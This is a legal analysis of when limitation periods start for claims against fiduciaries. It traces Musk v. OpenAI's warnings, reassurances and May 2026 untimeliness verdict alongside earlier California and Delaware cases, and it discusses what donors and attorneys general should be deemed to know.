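People are supposed to be able to trust a fiduciary, so courts expect them to check less. In 1935 Walter Hobart owned 833⅓ shares in his family's company. Hobart said that its president, a lawyer named Greene, told him they were worth no more than $25 each. Hobart had thought they were worth $100 or more, and he was already fighting Greene and others in court over his father's will. When his own lawyer asked whether he wanted to investigate, Hobart said he would take Greene's word, and he sold. Greene denied giving the $25 figure but testified that he had believed the shares were worth $55. Hobart sued in June 1941, more than five years after the sale, and a jury believed him.

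Chief Justice Gibson (1945), in *Hobart v. Hobart Estate Co*, held that the jury could reasonably find the claim to be in time. Greene's statements might have lulled Hobart into doing nothing and dispelled any earlier doubts about Greene's honesty. Because Greene was also a fiduciary, facts that would normally call for an investigation might not arouse suspicion. The claim could be in time even if Hobart could have found out sooner, because having the means to find out counts as knowledge only when something has created a duty to inquire.

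Florrie Miller's case went the other way. When she divorced, she gave up her interest in her husband's stock in the engineering company Bechtel for $147,000, half the value that a shareholders' agreement put on it. In October 1972 her new lawyer asked her husband's lawyer for a copy of the agreement and the basis of the valuation. Another of her lawyers repeated the request in February 1973 and threatened to sue for the information. Nobody seems to have supplied it, and her lawyers let the matter drop. Miller sued in January 1978, alleging that her former husband had sold the stock in 1977 for more than $2 million.

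In *Miller v. Bechtel Corp* (1983), the court held by five votes to two that she had sued too late. Justice Mosk accepted for the sake of argument that her husband, as a fiduciary, had owed her full information, but held that she had to investigate once she knew of facts that would make a prudent person suspicious. Her lawyers' letters showed serious doubts, so Mosk treated her as knowing what they would have learned by persisting. He did not suggest that people wronged by a fiduciary must normally search public records. But after her suspicions arose, those records would have shown her that the stock's value had risen by 270% within nine months of the settlement.

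Chief Justice Bird dissented. She wrote that new lawyers routinely ask about a client's affairs, and that a suspicion starts the limitations period only if it rests on facts that would make a reasonable person suspect fraud. Miller also had a good reason to stop asking, because her lawyer had heard that a subpoena might cost her husband his job, and she depended on him for support. Bird feared that the ruling would discourage lawyers from looking into a new client's past dealings.

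Her concern applies to overseers too. A trustee who writes to ask whether a lab's nonprofit still controls it creates a dated record of doubt that a trustee who never asks avoids. Keeping quiet isn't safe, however, because the test includes what a reasonable person would have suspected. The majority's view that an unanswered question should increase suspicion also has some merit, for the reason Grossman gave about silent sellers. That argument is weaker here because Bechtel kept its finances confidential as a matter of policy, so its silence had a possible innocent explanation.

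Hobart and Miller both trusted a fiduciary after having doubts. But Hobart received a specific answer from a man who claimed to know more about the company than anybody else, and he heard nothing to contradict it for years. Miller's lawyers received no answer. The stage of each case also mattered, because Gibson asked only whether the evidence allowed the jury's finding, while Mosk thought the facts were too clear to need a jury.

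In *Choi*, the fiduciaries kept helping after the clients knew something was wrong. Nelson and Jeannie Choi had bought a retirement plan made up mostly of life insurance. They said their financial advisers had called the plan "bullet proof". In November 2006 the US tax authority sent a list of the plan's defects. In September 2007 an adviser emailed that there would be penalties, but a tax deduction and an offer from the insurer might offset them. Mr Choi replied that the insurer had sold them a "bad product". The advisers kept working with the couple to reduce the penalties, and the Chois did not sue them until November 2010.

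The Chois argued that the time limit for suing should not run while the advisers were still acting for them. California has such a rule for clients who sue their lawyers, but the state's Court of Appeal refused to extend it. Even if the advisers were fiduciaries, the Chois had known enough by September 2007 to suspect that bad advice had harmed them. The adviser was optimistic about how much of the loss they might recover, but this did not hide the loss.

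They might have had a stronger argument in estoppel. On the day of the hearing, their lawyer tried to introduce evidence that the advisers had told them to be patient and not to sue. The judge refused to consider it because the deadline for evidence had passed, so no court decided whether estoppel would have saved the claim.

A claimant in a fiduciary relationship can accept what the fiduciary says without checking it, and is excused for missing some signs that would alert a stranger. The fiduciary's silence can also count as concealment, because a fiduciary has to disclose important facts. But the claimant still has to prove that they discovered the wrong late, and must investigate once the facts would make even a trusting person suspicious. These allowances help only someone to whom the fiduciary owes a duty. A donor whose gift created a charitable trust may qualify, but a regulator would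 find it much harder to do so.

### Wrongs committed in small steps

An overseer who sues over mission drift may have noticed its early steps years before. Jamshid Aryeh, who ran a copy shop, had a similar problem on a smaller scale. He leased two copiers from Canon and soon noticed that its meter readings were wrong. He concluded that technicians had run at least 5,028 test copies at his expense over 17 visits between February 2002 and November 2004. He sued in January 2008. He had four years to sue, and the lower courts held that this period began with the first overcharge in 2002, so he had sued too late.

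Two doctrines might have helped Aryeh. Under the continuing violation doctrine, a court treats a series of wrongs as one, and the time limit for suing over all of them starts with the last. Under continuous accrual, each wrong has its own time limit. *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013) applied continuous accrual because Canon had a continuing duty that it could breach repeatedly. Aryeh could therefore sue over charges from the four years before his lawsuit, but not older ones. The continuing violation doctrine did not apply because it was for wrongs that "became apparent only through the accumulation of a series of harms", and each of Canon's overcharges was a separate wrong that he could have sued over.

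Without continuous accrual, a company that escaped a lawsuit over its first breach could keep committing the same breach forever with impunity. *Brumfield v. Choi* (2017), an unrelated California Court of Appeal case, repeats *Aryeh*'s phrase "immunity in perpetuity" to describe this.

Drift could fit either doctrine. If a lab breaches its duty each time it licenses the charity's technology too cheaply, an overseer who did not challenge the first licence could still challenge the recent ones. If no single decision looked wrongful, the overseer could argue that the series should count as one wrong, which would preserve a claim over the early steps too. An overseer who objected to each step at the time would find that harder to argue. Neither doctrine helps much if the lab committed one large wrong, such as a transfer of assets, and the later events were only its consequences.

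### Delaware and laches

Many American companies, including OpenAI, are incorporated in Delaware. Delaware law usually governs disputes between these companies and their shareholders or directors, even in another state's courts. But another state's law may govern claims about a charity's assets. Gonzalez Rogers let Musk rely on a California charity statute because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California and did its main work there.

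Delaware also allows three years for most such claims. Its courts extend the time if the facts were so hidden that a reasonable person could not have found them, or if the defendant fraudulently concealed them. They can also extend it for a claimant who relied in good faith on a fiduciary who was secretly self-dealing, even if the fiduciary did not actively conceal it. Delaware lawyers call this rule equitable tolling, though it differs from the Californian rule of that name. All these extensions end once the claimant is on inquiry notice.

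Inquiry notice can come early. In September 2010 the US Department of Justice accused Google and several other companies of agreeing not to recruit one another's employees. Google settled the same day, denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. Shareholders sued its directors and officers in February 2014. They pointed out that emails showing the chief executive's involvement had become public only in 2012, and that Google's announcement had played down the settlement. A California appeal court, applying Delaware law, held that the time limit for suing had begun to run in 2010, because the government had publicly accused senior executives of breaking the law and shareholders did not need proof to start asking questions.

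In the Google case, the government had already worked out what was wrong. A Delaware court was more generous to shareholders in a 2007 case about the food company Tyson, which had allegedly granted executives stock options just before announcements that would raise the share price. The dates of the grants and announcements were public, but the court did not expect shareholders to compare the two sets of records to find the pattern. Drift that is visible only by comparing years of licences, budgets and appointments looks more like the Tyson case. After a detailed newspaper investigation or a director's public resignation letter, it would look more like the Google case.

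Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most disputes over directors' duties, also applies laches, a defence against claimants whose unreasonable delay has harmed the defendant. The harm might be lost evidence, or money that other people invested in the meantime. Laches has no fixed deadline, but judges normally use the three-year limit as a guide and can depart from it in unusual circumstances. An overseer who wants a court to undo a restructuring therefore cannot count on having the full three years, because more investors may come to rely on the new structure each month.

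### Suspicion, reliance and actual knowledge

The time limit for bringing a claim can start to run once someone suspects a wrong. But to win a fraud claim, the claimant must show reasonable reliance, meaning that they believed the false statement, acted on it, and were reasonable to do so. A person is liable for helping someone breach a fiduciary duty only if they had actual knowledge of the breach.

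A donor can be suspicious and still rely on what executives say. Someone who worries, asks, hears a convincing answer and then gives money has relied on that answer, which is why Gonzalez Rogers would not treat Musk's early suspicions as conclusive before trial. Suspicion can also come after reliance, as when a donor reasonably relies on a promise in 2022, has reason to suspect in 2024 that it was false, and runs out of time to sue in 2027.

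Gibson noted that a claimant's negligence is no defence to a prompt lawsuit over deliberate fraud, but that a claimant who sues late must show that they were not negligent in failing to discover it. A donor who never read a lab's public announcements might therefore win if they sued in the second year but lose the same case if they waited until the fifth.

The standard for helping with a breach is much stricter. In the part of *Musk v. Altman* about Microsoft's alleged role, Gonzalez Rogers explained that the helper must have known of the specific wrong. In the words of an earlier case, "a hunch that something fishy was going on" is not enough. Circumstantial evidence can prove that the helper knew, but deemed knowledge does not count. An investor who ignores a worrying rumour could therefore lose the right to sue without becoming liable for helping. A director who did the same might face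 a greater risk of liability, because directors can have a duty to respond to red flags.

### Working through a set of facts

1. Identify the claim, the state whose law applies and the length of the time limit. Attorneys general may have different limits from private claimants.
2. Find the date when the wrongful act first caused real harm. If the lawsuit came within the limit from that date, skip to step 8.
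3. Otherwise, find the first date when the claimant, or the claimant's lawyers or other agents, had facts that would make a reasonable person suspicious. Allow for trust if the defendant was the claimant's fiduciary.
4. Work out what a reasonable investigation would then have revealed, and when. Do this separately for each claim.
5. Place every reassurance on the timeline. One that came before the suspicious facts may explain why the claimant saw no need to investigate. A later one helps only if it would have satisfied a reasonable investigator, knowingly hid the facts that an investigation would have found, or persuaded the claimant not to sue yet.
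6. Add any true pause, such as the period of a tolling agreement.
7. If the claim is still too late, look for a separate breach within the time limit.
8. If the claimant wants a court to undo a transaction, check whether delay has harmed the defendant enough for laches to apply.

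## Musk v. OpenAI as a sequence of warnings and reassurances

Elon Musk gave his co-founders an ultimatum in September 2017 and filed suit nearly seven years later, which a jury found was too late. In between, he saw a series of warning signs, and management offered reassurances after several of them.

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million. He paid $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and spent $12.7 million on its office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. He says he gave the money on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly. If so, his gifts created a charitable trust, meaning property that the holder must use for a particular charitable purpose. OpenAI replied that the gifts were for its general purposes, and that Musk could not sue because he had paid through intermediaries, which legally owned the money before passing it on. Judge Yvonne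 Gonzalez Rogers rejected the intermediary argument and left the dispute over conditions for trial.

### What Musk saw and what he did not

The table below draws on the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, which Gonzalez Rogers issued in January 2026. Musk's account of what Altman told him in 2020 and 2023 comes from the trial. The last column lists facts that Musk probably did not know at the time, though some of Microsoft's terms may have been public.

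| Date | Warning sign | What management said | What remained hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2017 | The other founders seem to favour a for-profit affiliate, and Musk gives his ultimatum | Altman is "enthusiastic" about the nonprofit structure; Greg Brockman would like to continue with it | Brockman asks in his private notes what will take him to $1 billion |
| November 2017 to January 2018 | Nothing new | Brockman and Ilya Sutskever present ways to raise more charitable money; Brockman later says OpenAI will try its best to remain a nonprofit | Brockman writes that "we truly want the b-corp", a type of for-profit company |
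| 31 August 2018 | Altman sends Musk a draft term sheet for a for-profit company, OpenAI LP | The term sheet itself; Musk does not reply | Altman had described a commercial venture to Microsoft in March |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces OpenAI LP as a "capped-profit" company | Investors know they "should never expect a profit" | The cap is above $250 billion |
| After March 2019 | Nothing that Musk could easily see | Apparently nothing to Musk | OpenAI moves all its employees and "substantially all" its intellectual property into the for-profit |
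| July 2019 | Microsoft announces a $1 billion investment | No recorded statement to Musk | Microsoft can receive up to $20 billion and has a year's exclusive right to commercialise one model |
| September 2020 | Microsoft gets an exclusive licence to the language model GPT-3; Musk posts that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft" | By Musk's account, Altman texts him that the technology will stay open to all | The next month, Microsoft executives discuss "effectively owning" what was presumably OpenAI |
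| March 2021 | Microsoft invests another $2 billion | No recorded statement to Musk | Microsoft can receive up to $12 billion from this investment and gains wider commercial rights |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion | By Musk's account, Altman offers him shares | A 2022 plan to remove the nonprofit "from formal control" |

Management's answers got narrower over time. In September 2017 Altman and Brockman both spoke of keeping the nonprofit structure. Four months later Brockman promised only to try to keep it. By March 2019 Altman was telling Musk what investors had been warned to expect, and in 2020 he talked about access to the technology. OpenAI could hardly have repeated the 2017 answer after it announced a for-profit subsidiary. But an overseer who kept all the answers in one file could have seen that each new one left out something the previous one had covered.

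Musk obtained Brockman's notes only by suing. On 6 November 2017, after a meeting with Musk, Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". If they were setting up a for-profit three months later, he wrote, "then it was a lie". He predicted that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him".

Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury could read these notes as evidence that Brockman intended to deceive Musk. More charitably, Brockman may have been reminding himself not to make a promise he might break. He also wrote that taking the nonprofit from Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt", which suggests he had considered it and had qualms. The notes are weaker evidence about Altman, because Brockman wrote the most damaging lines more than six weeks after Altman's email, and Altman may have meant what he said in September.

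When Altman described OpenAI's planned commercial venture to Microsoft in March 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, immediately wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He could not imagine that they had funded open research so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott was an outsider who did not need Brockman's notes or hindsight to see the problem, so his reaction supports OpenAI's argument that Musk should have been suspicious once he had the term sheet. It also supports Musk's argument that the people running OpenAI should have known that donors would object.

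The most misleading reassurance may have been the one from March 2019, when Altman told Musk that investors should never expect a profit. Investors could receive more than $250 billion before the nonprofit got a share of what was left, and nothing in the record suggests that Altman told Musk this. His statement could have been an honest warning about a risky venture, but someone who read it next to "capped-profit" would probably have imagined a much lower limit.

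### Counting back from the lawsuit

Musk filed his federal lawsuit on 5 August 2024. The charitable trust claim had a three-year limit, so it was in time only if he neither discovered the breach nor should have discovered it before 5 August 2021. His other main claim, unjust enrichment, alleged that OpenAI and its leaders had unfairly kept the benefit of his gifts. It had a two-year limit, so the cut-off for discovery was 5 August 2022. In November 2024 he added Microsoft to the case, accusing it of helping with the breach. That claim had a three-year limit, so its cut-off was November 2021.

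| When the time limit started | End of the three-year limit | End of the two-year limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2019: OpenAI announces the for-profit | March 2022 | March 2021 |
| September 2020: Musk's "captured" post | September 2023 | September 2022 |
| March 2021: Microsoft's second investment | March 2024 | March 2023 |
| January 2023: the $10 billion deal | January 2026 | January 2025 |

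Musk's claims would have been timely only if the time limit had started in January 2023. If the limit for the charitable trust claim started with his 2020 post, he filed that claim more than ten months late.

According to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026), the verdict form used August 2021 as the cut-off for all the claims against OpenAI and its leaders. A two-year limit for unjust enrichment would put the cut-off for that claim in August 2022. The difference did not help Musk, because anyone who should have discovered the wrong before August 2021 was too late under either cut-off.

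Musk first sued in state court on 29 February 2024 but withdrew the case in June, the day before a hearing. If the three-year limit started with Microsoft's investment in March 2021, his first lawsuit was in time and his second was five months late. Both were late if it started with his 2020 post.

### OpenAI's case that he knew

The evidence for the earliest date came from Musk himself, who testified before trial that in 2017 he had "started to suspect that he was being swindled". In a motion asking the judge to rule without a trial, OpenAI (2025) added that he had halted his quarterly payments in August 2017, a month before Altman wrote to reassure him. OpenAI argued that a donor suspicious enough to stop paying had every reason to investigate.

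This evidence fitted some of Musk's claims better than others. Someone who suspects a lie in 2017 may have to sue over it promptly. But a threat of harm alone does not start the time limit for suing, and in 2017 OpenAI had not yet created a for-profit subsidiary or moved assets into it. Musk's suspicions could therefore hardly have started the time limit for a claim that OpenAI later misused charitable property.

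The documents from 2018 and 2019 were therefore more useful to OpenAI. Altman sent Musk the draft term sheet just over six months before the public announcement, then sent him a draft of the announcement. Musk answered neither message, but on the day of the announcement he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had "no financial interest" in the for-profit company. OpenAI emphasised that Musk knew enough to protect his own position but did not allege fraud for another five years. Microsoft's first investment was also public by July 2019.

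At trial, OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, also showed that Musk had a source inside OpenAI, Shivon Zilis, who was both a member of its board and an employee of Musk's. Savitt used her messages to argue that she kept Musk informed after he left the board in February 2018 and that Musk wanted her to continue, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk accuses OpenAI's leaders of 'looting the nonprofit' in court testimony* (2026). Musk agreed that she had helped him and OpenAI communicate. This does not prove she told him about the profit cap or the transfer of assets, and as a director she also owed duties to OpenAI. But it made it harder for Musk to argue that he had no way of finding out.

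OpenAI had a simpler argument on unjust enrichment. Musk made his last payment on 14 September 2020. If the claim arose by then, his two years to sue ended by September 2022, almost two years before he sued.

OpenAI offered a different explanation for Musk's delay in suing. Altman and Brockman told the jury that Musk had demanded control of the company and left when they refused. He founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. According to Savitt, Musk held back his claims until he needed to use them against a rival.

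### Musk's case that he did not

Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually, so no early step revealed where it was heading. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that his lawyers made two arguments. The first was that the breach was not complete until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed OpenAI's profit caps. The second was that, even if the breach happened earlier, he did not know about it until then. The first would succeed even if he had read every document OpenAI sent him, but the second required him to show that a reasonable person would not have found out sooner.

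The first argument depended on Musk accepting some kind of for-profit company, and he did. In the founders' early discussions, he had suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which would serve as OpenAI's "cash cow". He testified that he did not mind a for-profit arm if it served the nonprofit and limited what investors could earn. If that was his view, he learned of a permissible change, not a breach of trust, from the 2018 term sheet and the 2019 announcement.

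But this answer made his main claim harder to prove. Musk said he had donated on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit. For his lawsuit to be in time, that condition had to allow a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 but be broken by the same subsidiary in 2023. A condition could work that way. A museum may run a gift shop, and Musk's lawyer Steven Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos. But Musk needed to show that he and OpenAI had understood the condition in roughly that way when he donated.

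Musk's best evidence for the second argument was the profit cap and the asset transfer. He called the cap "illusory" and OpenAI's public disclosures "bare bones". An overseer who knows only that a subsidiary exists might accept it as a way of raising money, but see it as the end of the nonprofit's independent work after learning that it now has all the staff and nearly all the intellectual property.

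OpenAI could answer that the word "capped" raises the obvious question of how large the cap is. Its announcement had also said that employees would receive capped returns from the new company, which suggested they would work there. A reasonable investigator would have asked about both. It is less clear that Musk would have got an answer, because he had left the board by then and donors have no general right to see a charity's internal documents. If OpenAI would have refused to tell him, his failure to ask should count less against him.

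### The 2020 post and Altman's reply

Musk's strongest example of an effective reassurance was a text message Altman sent in 2020. On 22 September, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Two days later, Musk wrote on Twitter that this "does seem like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, centered his short cross-examination of Musk on that post. Cohen first got Musk to agree that he had described himself as "literal" and as someone who says what he means, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He then showed Musk the post, which was written more than a year before the November 2021 cut-off for the claim against Microsoft. Musk said he had meant it at the time, but Altman had later reassured him.

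Reporters described that reassurance differently. Michigan Public reported that Altman told Musk the product would remain open and available to all. The Mendocino Voice reported that, by Musk's account, he was told OpenAI was still on mission and "free to release" its technology. Musk could have tested the promise of openness by watching whether OpenAI released its models. The second claim could be true even if OpenAI never released them, and he could have checked it only by reading the contract with Microsoft. The two companies' 2019 agreement had barred OpenAI from making one model open source for a year.

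Musk had made his last payment ten days before his post, so Altman's reply could not have persuaded him to give more. At most, it persuaded him to wait. The reply would have mattered little to a claim about fraudulent fundraising, but it became central once the argument was about delay.

Altman's reply also left a large part of Musk's complaint unanswered. Musk had said that another company controlled OpenAI. By Musk's account, Altman mainly addressed who could use the technology. But a company can offer its products to everyone and still make its decisions to suit its largest investor.

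### Three phases of trust

On the second day of his testimony, Musk described three phases in his view of OpenAI. At first he was "enthusiastically supportive". Then he became "a little uncertain" that it was keeping to its mission. Finally, he concluded that "they were looting the nonprofit".

Musk said the final phase began with the $10 billion deal. Its size convinced him that Microsoft expected a large return and that OpenAI was no longer a charity in any real sense. He said he had texted Altman to ask what was going on, and that Altman's offer of a chance to own shares "felt like a bribe". Savitt asked why he had not sued after leaving the board in 2018. Musk replied, "I would have sued sooner ..."

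Musk's account of a phase of uncertainty is believable, since gradual change and repeated reassurance would produce a long period between trust and certainty. But it was a risky legal argument, because suspicion can start the time limit for suing well before certainty arrives. Musk invited jurors to ask when his uncertainty began and what he had done about it. His earlier testimony that he felt swindled in 2017 was also hard to reconcile with being only a little uncertain later.

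The contracts only partly fit Musk's three phases. He said he had accepted the 2019 and 2021 investments because Microsoft's returns were capped, but the 2023 contract had a cap too. The cap was 20 times the investment in 2019, six times in 2021 and, initially, six times in 2023. By that measure, the first deal was the most generous to Microsoft, and the third was no more generous than the second.

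The 2023 deal did have a new feature, a $60 billion cap that would grow by 20% a year from 2025, doubling roughly every four years. That supports Musk's claim that the cap had stopped being a real constraint. The deal also involved much more money. Still, someone who knew the terms of all three deals might have become alarmed in 2019, so it mattered a great deal whether Musk knew them or could have found out.

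### Why a jury had to decide

OpenAI wanted Gonzalez Rogers to end the case in January 2026 by ruling that Musk had sued too late. She could do so only if there was no genuine dispute about any fact that mattered, and she had to read the evidence in the way most favourable to Musk. In an earlier case, a federal court called meeting this standard an "extremely difficult burden" for a defendant seeking a ruling on notice before trial.

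Both sides accepted that most of the emails and contracts existed, but they disagreed about what a reasonable person in Musk's position would have concluded from them. Musk's testimony about 2017 could mean that he knew the founders were deceiving him, or that he was worried and Altman and Brockman then reassured him. He had stopped the quarterly payments, which suggests distrust, but he kept paying the rent, which suggests some remaining trust. After leaving the board, he gave just under $10 million more. The 2019 messages could have revealed the wrong or helped to hide it. Gonzalez Rogers concluded in her order that a jury would have to choose between these accounts.

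The ruling did not mean that the judge found Musk's account persuasive, because before trial she could not weigh his credibility against Altman's and Brockman's. She could do so after three weeks of testimony, and she had apparently reached a firm view by the time the jury returned.

The case was much narrower by then. Musk's complaint of November 2024 had contained 26 claims. Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed many of them, and in October 2025 Musk gave up a claim that he and OpenAI had an implied contract. His two fraud claims survived the January ruling, but he then asked to drop them to "streamline" the case. She agreed on 24 April 2026, three days before jury selection (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). That left the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment against OpenAI and its leaders, and the claim that Microsoft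 had helped with the breach.

After Musk dropped the fraud claims, he no longer had to prove that Altman and Brockman had lied to him, or that he had reasonably believed them when he gave money. He needed their reassurances mainly to explain why he had waited to sue. The jurors heard about Altman's email and Brockman's notes, but nobody asked them to decide whether either man had committed fraud.

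### The verdict of 18 May 2026

*Jurors in Musk-OpenAI trial in US face tough call* (Swift, 2026) reports that the verdict form had eight questions, three of them about time limits. The nine jurors began deliberating on the morning of Monday 18 May and took about two hours. Daily Journal reported that their verdict interrupted a hearing on what Musk should receive if he won. Musk's expert had been testifying for an hour about how to trace $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations.

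The jury unanimously found that the statute of limitations barred both the charitable trust claim and the unjust enrichment claim. Under the verdict form's instructions, jurors then skipped the remaining questions, according to Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*. They therefore did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether anyone had breached it, or whether anyone had unfairly profited. Nor did they decide OpenAI's defences of laches and of unclean hands, meaning misconduct by the person suing.

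Accounts differ slightly on how the jury handled the claim against Microsoft. Daily Journal wrote that the jury found for Microsoft because of the time limit. Chakraborty's description of the verdict form has jurors skipping that claim after answering the first two questions about timing. Either way, the court dismissed the claim.

The verdict was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have reached a different result. OPB reported that she accepted it the same day as the court's own decision and dismissed the claims as untimely. She said "there's a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

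The form had no space for reasons, so jurors did not say when Musk should have discovered the alleged wrong, which document persuaded them, or what they thought of Altman's reassurances.

### The appeal

The next day Musk announced on X that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. He called the verdict a "calendar technicality", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). Savitt had already told reporters that the verdict was "not a technical decision" but a substantive one about a claimant who had held his claims back.

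Musk is right that the court did not decide whether OpenAI broke a charitable trust. This does not in itself give him grounds for appeal, because a late claim fails even if it would otherwise have succeeded. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be hard to win, since the jury had decided a question of fact and appeals courts normally defer to such findings. He would have a better chance if he could show that she made a legal mistake, for example in explaining the time limits to the jury.

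The appeals court does not seem to have ruled by early December 2026, so the dismissal stands. If Musk won the appeal, he would probably need another trial and would still have to prove that he had attached conditions to his gifts. The May trial did not cover his antitrust claims against OpenAI, but Swift (2026) reported that his lawyers were preparing for a possible second phase on them.

### What other overseers can learn from the case

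Musk lost even though he told the jury that Altman had reassured him. An overseer should therefore not count on management's reassurances to extend the deadline for suing, especially after writing down suspicions as specific as Musk's. Musk had kept Altman's text message, but he also had to persuade the jury that a reasonable person would have stopped worrying after reading it.

It is harder to say why the reassurance failed, because the verdict fits three explanations. Jurors may have thought that Musk never believed Altman, or that he did believe him but should have checked. Or they may have decided that the time limit had already started in 2019, so a message sent in 2020 came too late to delay its start. The first explanation would be no threat to an overseer who sincerely trusts a lab's management, but the second would be a serious one.

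The case also does not settle whether OpenAI has drifted from its mission. The jury did not reach the charitable trust claim, and even a complete verdict would have covered only part of the question. Gonzalez Rogers kept the dangers of AI out of the trial and refused to let Musk's expert discuss the risk of human extinction. "This is not a trial on the safety of AI," she said. A court's finding on whether OpenAI had kept its promises to a donor would not show whether its safety work had improved or got worse.

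Musk was also an unusual overseer. He had helped found OpenAI, received its draft documents, employed one of its directors and could afford any investigation he wanted. By the time he sued, he owned a competitor, and in February 2025 he and other investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. A small donor who had received only Altman's reassurances would have had much less reason to suspect wrongdoing and fewer ways to investigate it. The verdict does not bind a court hearing such a donor's case.

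## What each kind of overseer should be deemed to know

Musk's time limit for suing depended on when a reasonable person in his position would have suspected wrongdoing. When a lab changes gradually and its managers keep reassuring people, judges and juries can justify very different start dates. Starting the limit at the first real warning sign would make overseers act on weak evidence, but starting it only once they had strong evidence might mean labs have to defend decisions they made many years before.

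### The case for an early clock

Starting the time limit for a lawsuit early rewards people who pay attention. Gerrit De Vynck, who covered the trial for The Washington Post, told PBS NewsHour (Bennett and Holmes) that Musk said he was busy and had read only the first page of some documents he received. If not reading had given Musk extra time to sue, he would have been better off than a donor who read everything and spotted a problem in 2019.

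Evidence also gets worse with age. In 2026 jurors had to work out what people meant in emails and conversations from 2017. They had Brockman's private notes, but few executives write down their motives so frankly.

Claimants may also wait to see whether a venture succeeds. Suppose a donor objects to a lab's new for-profit company, which has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $100 billion in five years and will otherwise be worth nothing. If the donor can wait five years, they can avoid paying for a lawsuit over a company that will probably fail, and sue only if it is worth $100 billion. Meanwhile, managers and investors put years of work and money into the company without knowing that the donor may try to undo it.

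OpenAI's lawyers accused Musk of this kind of waiting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they also argued that OpenAI had spent his donations years before the time limit expired. A lawsuit filed before the money was spent could have done more to protect it.

These arguments are weaker for charities than for businesses. When a donor enforces a charitable trust, the recovered property normally goes back to charitable use, so the donor has less to gain by waiting than an investor would, unless the donor owns a competitor. Starting the limitation period early also hurts the wrong people. A careless investor who sues too late loses their own money, but when a careless donor does so, the public may lose a charity's assets even though it had no control over the donor.

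### The case for a late clock

Gradual change has no obvious starting date. A donor who sues over the first small step will probably lose, because the step may be harmless and managers can promise that it will go no further. If several donors sue over several such steps, the charity spends its money on lawyers and its managers learn to say less.

Starting the limitation period at the first warning sign also rewards managers who are good at reassuring people. Suppose two labs make the same changes. One ignores its donors' questions, and they sue in the second year. The other answers warmly, and its donors sue in the fifth. If the limit is three years, only the second lab's donors are too late. The doctrine of fraudulent concealment helps them only if they can prove that a manager knew the answer was false.

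Musk made a cruder version of this argument after the verdict. He wrote that the judge had given people "a free license to loot charities" as long as they could hide it for a few years, according to a press story reposted by AskHoma as *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The American Bazaar reported that he also said the precedent would be destructive to charitable giving in America. His lawyer Steven Molo had warned jurors in his opening statement that if they did not hold OpenAI liable, anyone could take over a nonprofit and use its assets to make money, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI verdict leaves bigger AI questions unresolved* (2026).

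Musk was wrong about secrecy, because the discovery rule stops the time limit on a lawsuit from starting if a lab really keeps its looting quiet. The verdict isn't a formal precedent either. The danger is greater when a lab changes in partly public steps and reassures anyone who asks about them, because its donors then see enough to start the time limit but not enough to justify a lawsuit.

Marcus's *The AI trial of the century ends with a whimper* argues that future labs now know they can start as nonprofits and convert "as long as you manage the timing". It considers the lack of a precedent worse than a ruling on the merits. That seems doubtful, because a ruling that OpenAI had done nothing wrong would have encouraged future labs much more. A lab also can't manage the timing for every possible claimant, since some have far longer to sue than Musk did.

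OpenAI's reply also claimed too much. Its lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the jury had found that Musk's stories were "just that: stories, not facts", and that OpenAI is a "mission-driven organization", Daily Journal reported. The jury never decided whether OpenAI is mission-driven. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026) described the verdict as being about "timing, not purpose".

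Legal scholars disagreed about the prospects for an appeal. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor, told The Wall Street Journal that courts rarely hear appeals on time limits because "it's usually a clear rule" (Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*). The length of the limit is clear, but its starting date was uncertain enough to need a jury. Murray and Andhov thought an appeal court might consider when a reasonable claimant should have understood that OpenAI had changed. They also concluded that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofit governance rules. That seems right, and is a good reason to give public officials more time to sue than donors.

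### Ten years for California's attorney general

California already gives its attorney general ten years after a claim accrues to enforce a charitable trust or recover a charity's property (Government Code section 12596). The same limit applies to lawsuits against people who aid or abet certain violations, who might include an investor. The limit once covered a narrower set of cases, and a California Legislature committee analysis (2015) describes a bill to extend it.

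If a claim against OpenAI accrued in March 2019, when it announced its for-profit subsidiary, a donor with no grounds for extending the deadline had until March 2022 to sue. The attorney general would have until March 2029, or until October 2035 for a wrong committed in the October 2025 restructuring. Musk's defeat did not affect either of the attorney general's deadlines. The office negotiated the terms of the 2025 restructuring, so it may not want to sue, and the agreement may limit what it can now challenge.

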